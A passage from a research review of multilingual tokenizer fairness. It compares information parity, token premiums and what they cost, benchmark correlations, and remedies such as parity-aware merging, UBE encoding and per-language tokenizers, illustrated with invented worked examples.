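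Newer models still show the same dependence on resources. *DEPART* (Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with 3.5 to 122 billion parameters on 15 benchmarks in 63 languages. It sorted the languages into five tiers by the amount of text and other resources available. The average score rose from 42% in the lowest tier to 70% in the highest. The models largely agreed on which languages were hard, with a median agreement of about 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. Any measure that separates well-resourced languages from poorly resourced ones will therefore correlate with benchmark scores for most models.

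IP can be a useful predictor even when it shares a common cause with performance. If developers release a model without testing it in Marathi, a low IP is a good reason to expect poor answers. But the correlation doesn't show that lowering the bit count without adding training data would improve the answers.

### Tests on newer models

Later work has mostly cited the 2024 result instead of repeating it. *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?* measured both IP and accuracy on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test with professional translations, but relied on Tsvetkov and Kipnis for the link between IP and task scores. Belebele was one of the less consistent benchmarks in the 2024 study. The token premium correlated more strongly with Mistral's scores than IP did (0.94 against 0.88), and IP's correlation with Gemma's scores was only 0.52.

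*Tokenization and Representation Biases in Multilingual Models on Dialectal NLP Tasks* (2025) tested both measures on dialects, using versions of Phi-3.5-Mini, Llama 3.2 and the older mBERT trained for each task. IP was a useful predictor of performance on topic classification. For finding the answer to a question in a passage, the token premium correlated strongly with performance in two of the models, and IP correlated moderately. For identifying the dialect, IP correlated negatively with performance, so models did worse where they needed fewer bits. This may be because a dialect close to the standard language is easy to predict but hard to tell apart from it.

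Glocker and colleagues also cite the 2024 correlations, but their own results include a counterexample. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 4B had better IP than the much smaller adapted models in Swedish, Central Kurdish and Southern Pashto, yet the adapted models did at least as well on grammar tests in those languages. Enlarging the adapted models improved their IP on paragraphs but hardly changed their grammar scores, so grammar seems to need little capacity.

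Other researchers look for predictors inside the model. Uppadhyay and colleagues compared a model's internal representations of sentences in each language with those of the English versions. An increase of one standard deviation in similarity was associated with scores 6.5 percentage points higher on knowledge tests and 9.4 points higher on reasoning tests. The number of tokens per word had no clear effect on average, although its effect on reasoning varied by about 6 points between models. They didn't include bit counts, so it is unclear whether similarity or bit counts would predict scores better. *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2026) similarly relates each language's alignment with English to Belebele accuracy in Qwen3 and Ministral-3.

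### One network with 85 tokenizers

Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where to Find Them*, approached the question from the opposite direction by holding the training text fixed. They used models that Clara Meister had trained with 85 different tokenizers. Every model had the same 24 layers and read the same documents in the same order. (The number of parameters still varied from 0.98 to 1.60 billion, since a larger vocabulary needs more of them.)

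For each benchmark, Schaeffer and Koyejo computed BPB on the questions and their reference answers, then correlated it with the models' scores. Lower BPB is better, so a perfect predictor would have a correlation of −1. Scores also vary between training runs of the same model, which limits how strong any correlation can be. The last column gives their estimate of this limit.

| Benchmark | Task | Correlation of BPB with score | Strongest possible, given noise |
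|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | English grammar | +0.02 | 0.90 |
| MBPP | short Python programs | −0.22 | 0.51 |
| HumanEval | Python functions | −0.28 | 0.77 |
| GSM8K | school maths problems | −0.30 | 0.66 |

Even for GSM8K, BPB accounts for less than a tenth of the variance in scores. Noise can't be the main reason the correlations are weak, since each is less than half the maximum that noise allows, and BLiMP, the least noisy benchmark, has the weakest correlation. All the models answered the same questions, so the number of bytes was constant and total surprisal would give the same correlations.

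Tomasz Limisiewicz, who also studies tokenizers, replied that researchers should instead measure BPB on unseen text from the training mixture. This gives a much stronger correlation with GSM8K scores, with a rank correlation of −0.65. Schaeffer and Koyejo object that a correlation between bits on one kind of text and scores on another doesn't show that the bits measure the skill. They add that the correlation's sign depends on the text used. For instance, models with higher BPB on multilingual text did better on BLiMP and MBPP.

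Their objection is reasonable if BPB is meant to explain the score, but weaker if it is only meant to predict it, because a correlation of −0.65 is useful for prediction whatever its cause. However, BPB on the same text predicted the other three benchmarks poorly, with correlations between −0.26 and +0.11.

### Format, decision and rendering

Schaeffer and Koyejo explain the weak link by dividing the bits of a correct answer into three parts. In a multiple-choice test, the model's probability for the exact reference answer is a product of three probabilities, so its surprisal is a sum:

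bits of the answer = −log₂ P(any option) − log₂ P(correct option | any option) − log₂ P(exact wording | correct option)

They call these the format, decision and rendering terms. The format term is small if the model assigns most of its probability to the offered options rather than other text. The decision term is small if the model assigns the correct option much more probability than the others. The rendering term is small if the model assigns high probability to the wording of the reference answer. If the test picks the option with the highest total probability, only the probabilities used to compute the decision term affect accuracy.

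Suppose a question asks for 2 + 3, the options are 5, 6 and 7, and a model can write each as a digit or a word. The reference answer is the digit "5". The probabilities below are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Format: any of the three options | 1/8 (3 bits) | 1/2 (1 bit) |
| Decision: 5, given one of the options | 1/2 (1 bit) | 1/4 (2 bits) |
| Rendering: "5" rather than "five" | 1/4 (2 bits) | 1/2 (1 bit) |
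| Total | 6 bits | 4 bits |
| Most probable option | 5 | 6 |

In model A, 6 and 7 each have a probability of 1/4, given that the answer is one of the options. In model B, 6 has a probability of 1/2 and 7 has 1/4. Model B needs a third fewer bits than model A for the correct answer, 7, but chooses 6.

To see which term varies in practice, Schaeffer and Koyejo analysed 49 models from two collections on four multiple-choice benchmarks, each scored in two ways. Every option had only one accepted wording, so the rendering term was zero. In all 16 comparisons, the decision term accounted for less than half of the change in BPB between tokenizers. When they scored the full text of the answers, the decision term's share ranged from 3% to 46%. So changing the tokenizer mostly changed how strongly the models expected an answer in the given form.

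Total BPB can still predict accuracy on some tests. Across 24 tokenizers, its rank correlation with accuracy was −0.81 on HellaSwag but only −0.37 on ARC-Easy. The decision term alone had stronger correlations, −0.94 on HellaSwag and −0.89 on ARC-Easy. HellaSwag may be a special case because people wrote its correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones, which gives an advantage to models that predict human writing well.

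The rendering term resembles the part of a translation's surprisal that comes from its wording rather than its meaning, such as the extra bits that arise because Sinhala spelling varies when written in Latin letters. IP includes all of these bits, but a multiple-choice score doesn't.

### How both results can hold

Model ability varied much more in the Llama 2 7B study than in Meister's, because Meister's models all learned from the same documents. Llama 2 7B's IP varied about threefold between languages, and its benchmark scores ranged from chance to well above it.

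A correlation depends on this range as well as on the accuracy of the prediction. Suppose bits predict a score with a typical error of 2 percentage points in both studies. If the predicted scores have a standard deviation of 10 points across languages, the correlation is 10 / √(10² + 2²) ≈ 0.98. If they have a standard deviation of 0.5 points across tokenizers, it is 0.5 / √(0.5² + 2²) ≈ 0.24. The second correlation is much lower even though the predictions are equally accurate. The same effect would explain why the correlation for Llama 2 7B falls to about 0.76 among the languages with a higher IP.

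The causes of the variation also differ. Training on more text in a language teaches a model the language's spelling, the usual form of an answer and the facts needed to choose correctly, so all three terms should fall together, whereas changing the tokenizer mainly affects the format term. Schaeffer and Koyejo note that earlier studies that found strong correlations between bits and scores also pooled models with different sizes and training data.

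Llama 2 70B's much lower IP for Burmese than for French is therefore good evidence that the model works less well in Burmese. The difference between an IP of 0.64 for Chinese and 0.69 for Danish is weak evidence of which language gets better answers. If a developer lowered the bit count for Burmese just by changing the tokenizer, the answers might not improve.

That last point is uncertain because the tokenizer experiment tested only English and code. Schaeffer and Koyejo cite a 2025 study by Lotz and colleagues in which the choice of tokenizer mattered little for English tasks but made a consistent difference for multilingual ones. An experiment with many tokenizers and parallel benchmarks in several languages would help settle it.

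### A measure built from task scores

Researchers can also measure disparity directly from benchmark scores, but benchmarks cover different languages and differ in difficulty. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Hu, Vulić and Korhonen, 2025) analyses 11 datasets, and Haitian Creole appears in only one, which is easy. Haitian Creole ranks among the ten best-served languages by average score, but 34th after the paper corrects for difficulty.

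Their correction assumes that each score is a sum of separate effects:

score = overall average + language effect + task effect + model effect + noise

They estimate these effects from 1,364 published scores for 13 models and model variants. Adding the language and task effects to the overall average gives the score a typical model would get on a given task in a given language, which they call the performance potential. The performance realisation ratio (PRR) is a model's actual score divided by this potential. To measure how uneven a model is, they divide the standard deviation of its PRRs by their mean.

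Suppose the overall average is 60, Spanish has an effect of +6, Burmese has −20, and a difficult task has −10. The potential on this task is then 56 for Spanish and 30 for Burmese. A model that scores 70 in Spanish and 36 in Burmese has PRRs of 1.25 and 1.20, and the unevenness is only about 2%. The model is better than average in both languages by nearly the same proportion, although it is right almost twice as often in Spanish.

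This follows from their definition of fairness, under which a fair model lets every language reach the level that is realistic with current resources. The measure can identify a model that neglects Burmese more than other models do. But it largely removes disadvantages that all models share, and the agreement between models in the tests by Uppadhyay and colleagues suggests that shared disadvantages are a large part of the problem. IP keeps these disadvantages because it compares each language with English in the same model.

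PRR reflects whether the model understood the question and chose the right answer, which bits miss. Format and rendering bits therefore count only if they affect the score. PRR also needs only published scores, so it can cover closed models such as GPT-4. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-4 had higher PRRs on average than the older, smaller models mBERT and mT5-Base, but its PRRs varied more across languages.

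Uppadhyay and colleagues criticise the additive formula because it has no term for a model being unusually good or bad in a particular language. These differences affect the PRR because they change the actual score, but the method can't separate them from noise. Uppadhyay and colleagues estimate that the differences are typically about 5 percentage points.

They also warn that measures of spread ignore the overall level. A model that scores 30% in every language has no spread, but it works poorly in all of them. *Skill Issue* (2026) found a milder case among three models on Global MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU. Gemma had the lowest average and the smallest spread across languages, while Qwen had the highest average and the largest spread. IP also ignores the overall level.

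Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes higher scores mean a more useful model, which researchers have rarely tested with real users. The correlations between IP and benchmark scores depend on the same assumption.

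## What unequal token counts cost, and what changes when they are equalised

Bits and benchmark scores don't show what people pay to use a model in their language, how long they wait for an answer, or how much text the model can take in at once. These depend on the number of tokens, which researchers compare using the token premium. For a parallel text that takes n_L tokens in language L and n_E tokens in English,

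token premium = n_L / n_E

*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) introduced this measure and argued that a high premium means higher prices, slower responses and less usable context. A high premium also reduces how much content a model sees during training, because developers usually set training length in tokens.

### A bill and a context window at a premium of 2

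Commercial services usually charge per token, and tokens the model writes cost more than tokens it reads. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) lists GPT-5 at $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The table applies these prices to an invented month of customer support. It also shows how much text fits into a 128,000-token context window (the most text a model can take into account at once), assuming about 1.25 tokens per English word.

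| | English | Language with a premium of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 4 million tokens, $5 | 8 million tokens, $10 |
| Output | 1 million tokens, $10 | 2 million tokens, $20 |
| Monthly bill | $15 | $30 |
| Text that fits into the window | about 100,000 words | the translation of about 50,000 English words |

The bill doubles because customers both write and read in the second language. If the model answered them in English, the bill would be $20. A conversation in the second language also fills the context window in half as many turns, and the service then has to drop or shorten earlier turns.

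Extra tokens add more waiting time when a model writes than when it reads. It writes one token at a time, so an answer with twice as many tokens takes about twice as long. Reading is faster because the model can process many tokens in parallel. Petrov and colleagues timed RoBERTa, a 2019 model that only reads text. Text in Shan, a language of Myanmar, needed almost 19 times as many tokens as English but took less than twice as long to process.

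If a language needs twice as many tokens as English for the same content, a billion training tokens in that language cover as much content as 500 million English tokens. The model may learn less from them than from a billion English tokens, which could make its answers in that language worse. A higher price doesn't affect the quality of an answer, so a speaker may pay twice as much for an equally good answer, or pay the English price for a worse one.

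### The gaps in 2023

Petrov and colleagues measured premiums on FLORES-200. With GPT-4's tokenizer, the premium was 1.6 for Italian, 2.6 for Bulgarian, 3.0 for Arabic and 15 for Shan. The tokenizer split one Shan word for "you", a consonant with three attached signs, into nine tokens, while the English word takes one.

Tokenizers that use bytes or characters instead of learned word pieces did not remove the gaps. The same text took 0.87 times as many UTF-8 bytes in Cantonese as in English and 3.94 times as many in Shan, a more than fourfold difference between Cantonese and Shan. Character counts had a similar spread, from 0.31 to 1.42 times the English count, so charging per character would also be unequal. A company could bill users with a separate, fairer tokenizer, but Petrov and colleagues point out that this would not change waiting times or how much text fits in the context window.

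*Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) compared the cost of using a commercial model in each language with the Human Development Index of the main country where that language is spoken. Costs tended to be higher for languages of less developed countries, with rank correlations of about −0.4 on all three tasks tested. Languages that cost more also tended to get worse results in fact-checking, where the correlation between cost and performance was −0.61. The correlation was weaker for summarising news (−0.23) and positive for summarising across languages (+0.27).

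### Premiums in 2026

Newer tokenizers have much lower premiums for many languages. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) counted tokens in professional translations of 1,997 English news sentences. The table gives some of the premiums.

| Language | OpenAI (GPT-4o, GPT-5) | Gemma 3 | Mistral | DeepSeek V3, V4 | Llama 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.31 | 1.55 | 1.58 | 1.56 |
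| Chinese | 1.26 | 1.09 | 1.40 | 0.95 | 1.31 | 1.03 |
| Arabic | 1.43 | 1.52 | 1.30 | 1.70 | 1.73 | 1.66 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 1.84 | 2.90 | 2.63 | 4.56 |
| Basque | 1.61 | 1.67 | 1.54 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 1.89 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 14.32 | 6.46 | 8.50 | 6.27 |

Arabic's premium fell from 3.0 with GPT-4's tokenizer to 1.43 with GPT-5's, although the test sentences differ. The median premium across 124 translations is between 1.69 and 2.15, depending on the tokenizer, so a premium of 2 is ordinary. Some scripts still have much higher premiums. *The African Language Tax* (2026) reports 7.36 for languages in the Ethiopic script with OpenAI's tokenizer and 2.47 with Gemma 4's. Switching tokenizers makes almost no difference for N'Ko, a West African script, because all four tokenizers in that comparison produce 8.7 to 8.9 tokens per word.

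The premium also falls when a tokenizer splits English into more tokens, so a low premium doesn't always mean few tokens. Serval measured a premium for French of 1.45 with the tokenizer that Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 share, and 1.31 with Mistral's. Although these premiums are close, the shared tokenizer splits the French text into about 122,000 tokens, compared with 71,000 for Mistral's. It also splits the English text into about 84,000, compared with 52,000 to 54,000 for the others. *M-GATE* (2026) gives the same warning about Claude 4.7 and 4.8, whose tokenizer averages 3.1 characters per token in English, while most others average 4.2 to 4.8.

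Comparing the prices of two services therefore means comparing what each charges for a whole document. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* finds that prices per token vary more between models than premiums vary between the languages it covers. An English conversation costs 16 times as much with GPT-4o as with Sarvam 105B, an Indian model. The premium matters most when people use the same model in different languages.

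Price bands can make the cost gap between languages larger than the token premium. Google charges $2 per million input tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro up to 200,000 tokens and $4 beyond that. Serval simulated a conversation in which each turn adds 5,000 English tokens, or the French equivalent at a premium of 1.41, and the service resends the whole history every turn. The higher price applies from turn 29 in French and turn 41 in English. From turn 29 to turn 40, a turn in French costs 2.8 times as much as the same turn in English.

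### Tokens per word

Some studies report tokens per word, known as fertility, instead of the premium. Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, measured it with six tokenizers on translations of the same sentences. The average ranged from 1.23 in English to 3.10 in Maltese, with Spanish at 1.46, Polish at 2.25 and Ukrainian at 2.66. Fertility also varied by tokenizer, and Greek took 2.29 tokens per word with Llama 4 Maverick but 5.73 with Qwen3.

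Ovcharov concludes that the same content costs 2.2 times as much in Ukrainian as in English by dividing Ukrainian's 2.66 tokens per word by English's 1.23, which ignores differences in word count. A translation can have fewer words than its source, especially in a language that uses endings where English uses separate words. Finnish has 2.4 times as many tokens per word as English, but if a Finnish translation had seven words for every ten English ones, it would have only about 1.7 times as many tokens in total.

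Fertility is more useful for comparing languages that build words in similar ways. Ukrainian has 18% more tokens per word than Polish, a related language with a similar system of endings. Ovcharov attributes the difference to training data, since Polish has about three times as much text as Ukrainian in CulturaX, a large web corpus.

### Cost and quality in 30 languages

In *Language Equality has a Price*, Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues (2026) measured both cost and quality by having nine models play 14 dialogue games, such as describing a word without using certain other words, in the 24 official EU languages and six others. The score, from 0 to 100, combines how often a model finished a game without breaking the rules and how well it played. Across all models, running the games in the median non-English language cost 31% more than in English, and scores were 10% lower.

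In the results for individual models, cost and quality don't always go together. The table lists scores in four languages next to Ovcharov's average tokens per word, which come from different tokenizers and are only a rough guide to cost.

| Language | Tokens per word | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.23 | 91.8 | 84.4 | 64.8 | 50.6 |
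| Spanish | 1.46 | 85.2 | 70.0 | 57.8 | 52.9 |
| Irish | 2.28 | 84.9 | 76.3 | 37.8 | 16.9 |
| Maltese | 3.10 | 92.0 | 75.6 | 64.3 | 34.2 |

GPT-5.4 played as well in Maltese as in English, even though tokenizers split Maltese words into many more pieces. Claude Opus 4.8 did worse in Spanish than in Irish, even though Irish has more tokens per word. GPT-5.4's Irish score was 92% of its English score, while Gemma's was 33%. Differences of a few points are less reliable, because each model played only one set of about 400 games per language. GPT-5.2 translated the games, and native speakers checked only six languages. Of those six, only English, the original language, is in the table. A poor translation could have lowered several models' Spanish scores at once.

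In *TokLens*, Chiu (2026) found that, across many models, languages with better tokenization tend to score higher on MMLU-ProX, a multilingual exam benchmark. The best predictor of scores was the share of words that the tokenizer keeps whole. But languages with more training text tend to have both better tokenization and better answers, and Chiu acknowledges that the study can't fully separate the effect of the tokenizer from that of the training data. In Ovcharov's comparison of seven models on Ukrainian grammar questions, models with more tokens per word scored somewhat lower (ρ = −0.43), but the result was far from significant. Researchers have to change the tokenizer and train new models to find out whether token counts affect quality.

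### Merging pairs for the worst-compressed language

Standard byte-pair encoding always merges the most frequent pair in the whole corpus. In the parity-aware version by Foroutan and colleagues, the language that currently needs the most tokens determines the next merge. It requires a training corpus with language labels and a small set of parallel sentences. At each step, the algorithm:

1. counts how many tokens the parallel sentences take in each language;
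2. selects the language with the highest count;
3. finds the most frequent pair in that language's part of the training corpus;
4. merges this pair wherever it occurs, in all languages.

It repeats these steps until the vocabulary is full. The finished tokenizer then splits new text in the same way as a standard one.

In the invented example below, the English part of the corpus contains the pairs *t h* 900 times, *i n* 700 times and *e r* 500 times. The language Y part contains *k a* 60 times and *m u* 50 times. No pair occurs in both languages, and merging one pair leaves the counts of the others unchanged. The table gives the number of tokens in the parallel sentences after each merge.

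| Merge | Standard: pair | English | Y | Parity-aware: pair | English | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 100 | 120 | | 100 | 120 |
| 1 | t h | 90 | 120 | k a | 100 | 106 |
| 2 | i n | 82 | 120 | m u | 100 | 95 |
| 3 | e r | 76 | 120 | t h | 90 | 95 |

The standard algorithm uses every merge on English, and the premium of Y rises from 1.2 to 1.58. The parity-aware algorithm applies merges to Y until English has the higher token count, then switches to English, which leaves a premium of 1.06. This lower premium comes with a longer training corpus, because the parity-aware merges remove only 1,010 tokens from it, while the standard merges remove 2,100.

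The parity-aware algorithm can keep choosing a language whose token count no longer falls, so one variant limits how often it may choose the same language within the last 100 merges. A hybrid variant uses standard merges for the first half of the vocabulary and parity-aware merges for the second.

### The Gini coefficient

To summarise inequality across many languages, Foroutan and colleagues use the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. If c₁ to cₙ are the average numbers of tokens per sentence in n languages, sorted from lowest to highest, then

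Gini = (1/n) × (n + 1 − 2 × Σ (n + 1 − i) cᵢ / Σ cᵢ)

For the standard tokenizer in the example, the weighted sum is 2 × 76 + 1 × 120 = 272 and the plain sum is 196, so the Gini is ½ × (3 − 2 × 272/196) ≈ 0.11. For the parity-aware one it is about 0.01. A value of 0 means that all languages take the same number of tokens. Doubling the coefficient gives the average difference between two languages as a share of the overall average, so a Gini of 0.11 corresponds to about 22%. (This average includes each language paired with itself, which matters little when there are many languages.)

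With 30 languages and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, parity-aware merging reduced the Gini coefficient from 0.064 to 0.007. The average difference in token count between two languages fell from about 13% of the mean to 1.4%. The average number of tokens per sentence stayed at about 36, but this average counts each language equally. In a real training corpus, where English is far more common, the extra tokens English needs when merges go to other languages would raise the average more.

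The 89% is also close to a best case, because Foroutan and colleagues chose the merges using one part of FLORES+ and measured the result on another part with very similar sentences. When they set a target for each language and measured progress on ordinary web text, the Gini fell only to 0.040. When 60 languages shared the vocabulary and the training corpus was different, it fell from 0.144 to 0.083, and the average sentence took about 5% more tokens.

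A simpler remedy is to train the tokenizer on equal amounts of text in every language. In Foroutan and colleagues' experiments with 30 languages, this reduced the Gini coefficient of standard byte-pair encoding only from 0.067 to 0.051. One reason the reduction was small, which Petrov and colleagues had anticipated, is that many European languages spell words such as *hotel* the same way and so share a token, while Korean needs its own. Another is that most tokenizers split text at spaces before merging, and no merge can cross these boundaries. Foroutan and colleagues cite *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (Arnett and others, 2025) on how strongly this initial split affects the vocabulary.

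Moving part of the vocabulary to other languages need not make English text much longer in tokens. Petrov and colleagues estimated that English would take only 10% more tokens with a third of GPT-4's vocabulary, because the rest consists of increasingly rare words and fragments. Serval, whose company is developing a French tokenizer, found a similar pattern with a vocabulary of 50,000. The French premium fell from about 1.8 with no French in the training text to 1.17 with 25% French. Increasing the share from 25% to 75% shortened French by only another 2.3% and lengthened English by 3.8%.

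### Effects on answers

To test whether fairer tokenizers change model quality, Foroutan and colleagues trained three 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. One used a standard tokenizer with a Gini coefficient of 0.067, and the others used hybrid tokenizers with Gini coefficients of 0.027 and 0.031. They did not train a model with the tokenizer that achieved the 89% reduction. They tested the models on 12 benchmarks in 22 languages.

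With the 0.027 tokenizer, average accuracy rose in 14 languages, fell in six and stayed the same in two. The mean change was about +0.2 percentage points, and most individual changes were within the standard error. Foroutan and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of systematic harm.

The result also suggests that unequal token counts were not a major cause of quality gaps between these languages, because more than halving the inequality hardly affected the scores. But the benchmarks were so hard for these models that small effects would not show in the scores. The standard model scored less than seven points above chance in 19 of the 22 languages, and no better than chance in Bengali and Tamil. The standard errors were between about 2 and 5 points, so the tests could have missed a real gain or loss of a few points in a single language.

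The inequality was also modest from the start. A Gini of 0.067 corresponds to an average difference of about 13% between languages, whereas Khmer takes six times as many tokens as English with some current tokenizers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what would happen to languages with very high premiums.

### Shorter encodings for three-byte characters

Parity-aware merging leaves the starting units unchanged, so a Devanagari character still begins as three bytes. *Universal Byte-Level Encoding* (Kim and Jung, 2026) changes the starting units. In UTF-8, a three-byte character uses 8 of its 24 bits to mark where characters begin and continue. UTF-16, another standard encoding, stores the same character in two bytes but also uses two bytes instead of one for English letters. The paper's method, UBE, keeps characters of one or two bytes in UTF-8 and converts the rest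 to UTF-16. It uses a separate set of 256 symbols for each encoding, so every symbol shows which one applies.

Kim and Jung trained pairs of tokenizers that differed only in this step. With vocabularies of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, UBE reduced the Gini coefficient of token premiums by 6% to 14%. The reduction was only 1.9% with 256,000 tokens, because a large vocabulary has room to merge the bytes of most common characters anyway. The table shows the results for 32,000-token tokenizers trained on text in 101 languages. Santali is an Indian language with its own script.

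| Starting units | Gini of premiums | Tokens per English sentence | Tokens per Santali sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTF-8 | 0.218 | 31.2 | 341 |
| UBE | 0.198 | 31.1 | 223 |
| UTF-16 for all characters | 0.160 | 41.3 | not given here |

UTF-16 has the lowest Gini coefficient, but English speakers would need a third more tokens. The Gini coefficient measures only relative differences, so it can fall when the language that needs the fewest tokens is made to use more. UBE reduces inequality less, but it doesn't increase the number of tokens English needs.

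UBE helps more in models that read bytes directly, because they have no merges to compensate for characters that take several bytes. It shortens their input by 29% to 33% in all 39 FLORES-200 languages written mostly in three-byte characters, so the same context window holds 1.4 to 1.5 times as much text.

Kim and Jung also trained language models with 182 million parameters to compare UBE with the standard encoding. Differences in bits per byte and benchmark scores were small, and neither encoding was consistently better. UBE fits 53% more Santali into the context window, but this need not improve the model's answers. The scripts that gained most are largely absent from the training text, so the model has had little chance to learn the languages that use them.

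### A Gini coefficient for bits per byte

Kim and Jung also calculate the Gini coefficient of BPB across 101 languages, always dividing by the original number of UTF-8 bytes. This coefficient therefore has the same bias between scripts as BPB.

Hindi has a byte premium of 2.37, so if the same text took equal total bits in Hindi and English, bits per byte (BPB) would be 0.42 in Hindi for every 1.00 in English, and the Gini coefficient would be 0.20. If BPB were 1.00 in both languages, the Gini coefficient would be 0, although the Hindi text would need 2.37 times as many bits.

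This Gini can also fall when the disparity in bits for the same content grows. Suppose the BPB is 1.00 in English and 0.50 in Hindi, and Hindi needs about 1.2 times as many bits as English for the same content. If a new tokenizer lowers the English BPB to 0.80 and leaves Hindi unchanged, the Gini falls from 0.17 to 0.12, but Hindi now needs about 1.5 times as many bits as English. In Kim and Jung's first training run, the Gini of BPB was slightly lower with UBE. Over three runs, it averaged 0.182 with both encodings, and they claim no advantage for UBE on this measure.

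### One tokenizer per language

In *MoTo*, Altıntaş and Raffel (2026) train a separate tokenizer with 8,000 tokens for each of 21 languages, instead of using one set of merges for all of them. They also adapt the initial split to each language. For example, the French tokenizer can learn *l'école*, "the school", as a single token, whereas Llama's always splits it at the apostrophe. The model's vocabulary is the union of all 21 vocabularies. Because many languages share tokens, it has 119,716 tokens rather than 168,000, slightly fewer than Llama 3's 128,256.

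The models had about 1 billion parameters and differed only in their tokenizer. Each was trained on a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 40% of it English. Compared with Llama 3's tokenizer, MoTo improved benchmark accuracy in 18 of the 21 languages, with the largest gains in languages such as Persian, Chinese, Japanese and Turkish. English accuracy stayed about the same, even though English had only 8,000 vocabulary tokens of its own.

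This seems to be stronger evidence that tokenization affects quality than the parity-aware experiment, but it doesn't isolate the effect of token counts. Ordinary shared tokenizers trained on the same mixture of languages as the model also beat Llama's in most languages, so part of MoTo's gain may come from fitting the tokenizer to the training text. Altıntaş and Raffel also trained only one model per tokenizer, so some differences between the models may be due to chance.

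MoTo also has to match its tokenizer to the language of the text. In a small test on addition problems written in words, choosing a tokenizer at random reduced its accuracy to about that of a byte-level model. Sentences that mix languages are also difficult, because the method currently applies one tokenizer to the whole text.

Altıntaş and Raffel suggest that MoTo's shorter token sequences may also have let the model learn from more text with the same compute. If so, some of the gain comes from seeing more text, and a developer could get it with any tokenizer by training for longer on the affected languages. Training every model on the same text, rather than the same number of tokens, is one way to check this. Kim and Jung did so for UBE, standard UTF-8 and UTF-16. UBE had the best BPB, but no encoding was consistently best on the benchmarks.

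## What equal information per token does and does not show

Companies usually charge the same price per token in every language, and a model does roughly the same amount of computation for each token. This suggests a test of fairness. If a Turkish token carries as much information as an English one, Turkish and English speakers get the same information for their money, so by this test the model treats them equally.

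Nobody appears to have proposed this test formally. Tsvetkov and Kipnis come close when they treat English as a stand-in for a model's most efficient encoding "as measured in bits per token", but their measure, IP, compares total bits.

The argument assumes that every token has the same price and takes the same amount of computation, and that the information in it is what the speaker wants to buy. The first assumption mostly holds for prices but only roughly for computation. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Removable and Irreducible*, point out that a model compares each token with the others in the text, so the computation for these comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens. With GPT-4's tokenizer, a text in Kannada, a South Indian language, takes 8.9 times as many tokens as its English version, so the comparisons take about 79 times as much computation. Whether the second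 assumption holds depends on what "information" means.

### Surprisal, entropy and meaning

The information in a text can be its surprisal under the model, its true entropy or its meaning. Surprisal depends on the model and falls as the model learns the language. True entropy is the average surprisal under the probabilities with which people actually produce the text, so it doesn't depend on any model. The two are related:

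average surprisal = true entropy + extra bits due to the model's errors

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the model's probabilities are correct. Suppose the next word in a sentence is *tea* half the time and *coffee* half the time, so the true entropy is 1 bit. A model that gives each word a probability of 1/8, and spreads the rest over words that never occur there, has an average surprisal of 3 bits, 2 of which are due to its errors.

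Meaning has no agreed unit, but a text and its translation should contain about the same amount of it. The meaning per token, relative to English, is therefore 1 divided by the token premium. In the invented example below, the three definitions give different results for the same translation.

| | English | Translation | Translation relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 25 | 50 | 2 |
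| Total surprisal | 100 bits | 200 bits | 2 |
| True entropy | 80 bits | 80 bits | 1 |
| Surprisal per token | 4 bits | 4 bits | 1 |
| Entropy per token | 3.2 bits | 1.6 bits | 0.5 |
| Share of the message per token | 4% | 2% | 0.5 |

Measured by surprisal, the two languages have equal information per token. But 120 of the translation's 200 bits come from the model's errors, compared with 20 of the 100 English bits. A speaker of the translation's language pays twice as much for the same message and gets nothing from the extra bits. The argument therefore fails if "information" means surprisal, the only one of the three that can be read directly from a model's output.

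Entropy is closer to what the speaker wants, although it also includes choices that don't affect the message, such as the variable spelling of Sinhala in Latin letters. The argument works best if "information" means meaning. But a translation has the same meaning per token as the English text only if it takes the same number of tokens, so equal information per token then means only that the token premium is 1.

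### Estimates of the true entropy

Nobody knows the true entropy of a text, but two recent experiments suggest that it is similar across translations. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru compressed 1,012 sentences from FLORES-200 with LZMA, a general-purpose compression program. They gave it sequences of written units as readers see them, so that scripts with three-byte characters would not be at a disadvantage. The compressed text was 1.02 times the English size for Hindi and Bengali, 1.04 for Telugu and Tamil, 1.06 for Kannada, 1.12 for Spanish and 1.15 for German.

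LZMA picks up patterns only from the sentences it compresses, and it may do so faster in some languages than in others. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru note that its output is an upper bound on the true entropy, and conclude that a better compressor would show even smaller differences between languages. That doesn't follow, because a better compressor might shrink the English text more than the Telugu text.

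In *Compute Optimal Tokenization*, Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained separate models for six languages, using the same amount of computation for each. Multiplying each language's lowest bits per byte (BPB) by the number of bytes it needs relative to English gives a rough estimate of the total bits for the same content. By this estimate, French needs 1% fewer bits than English, Russian 4%, Arabic 6%, Hindi 9% and Vietnamese 12%. They did not test the models on translations of the same text, so differences of this size could come from the web pages used.

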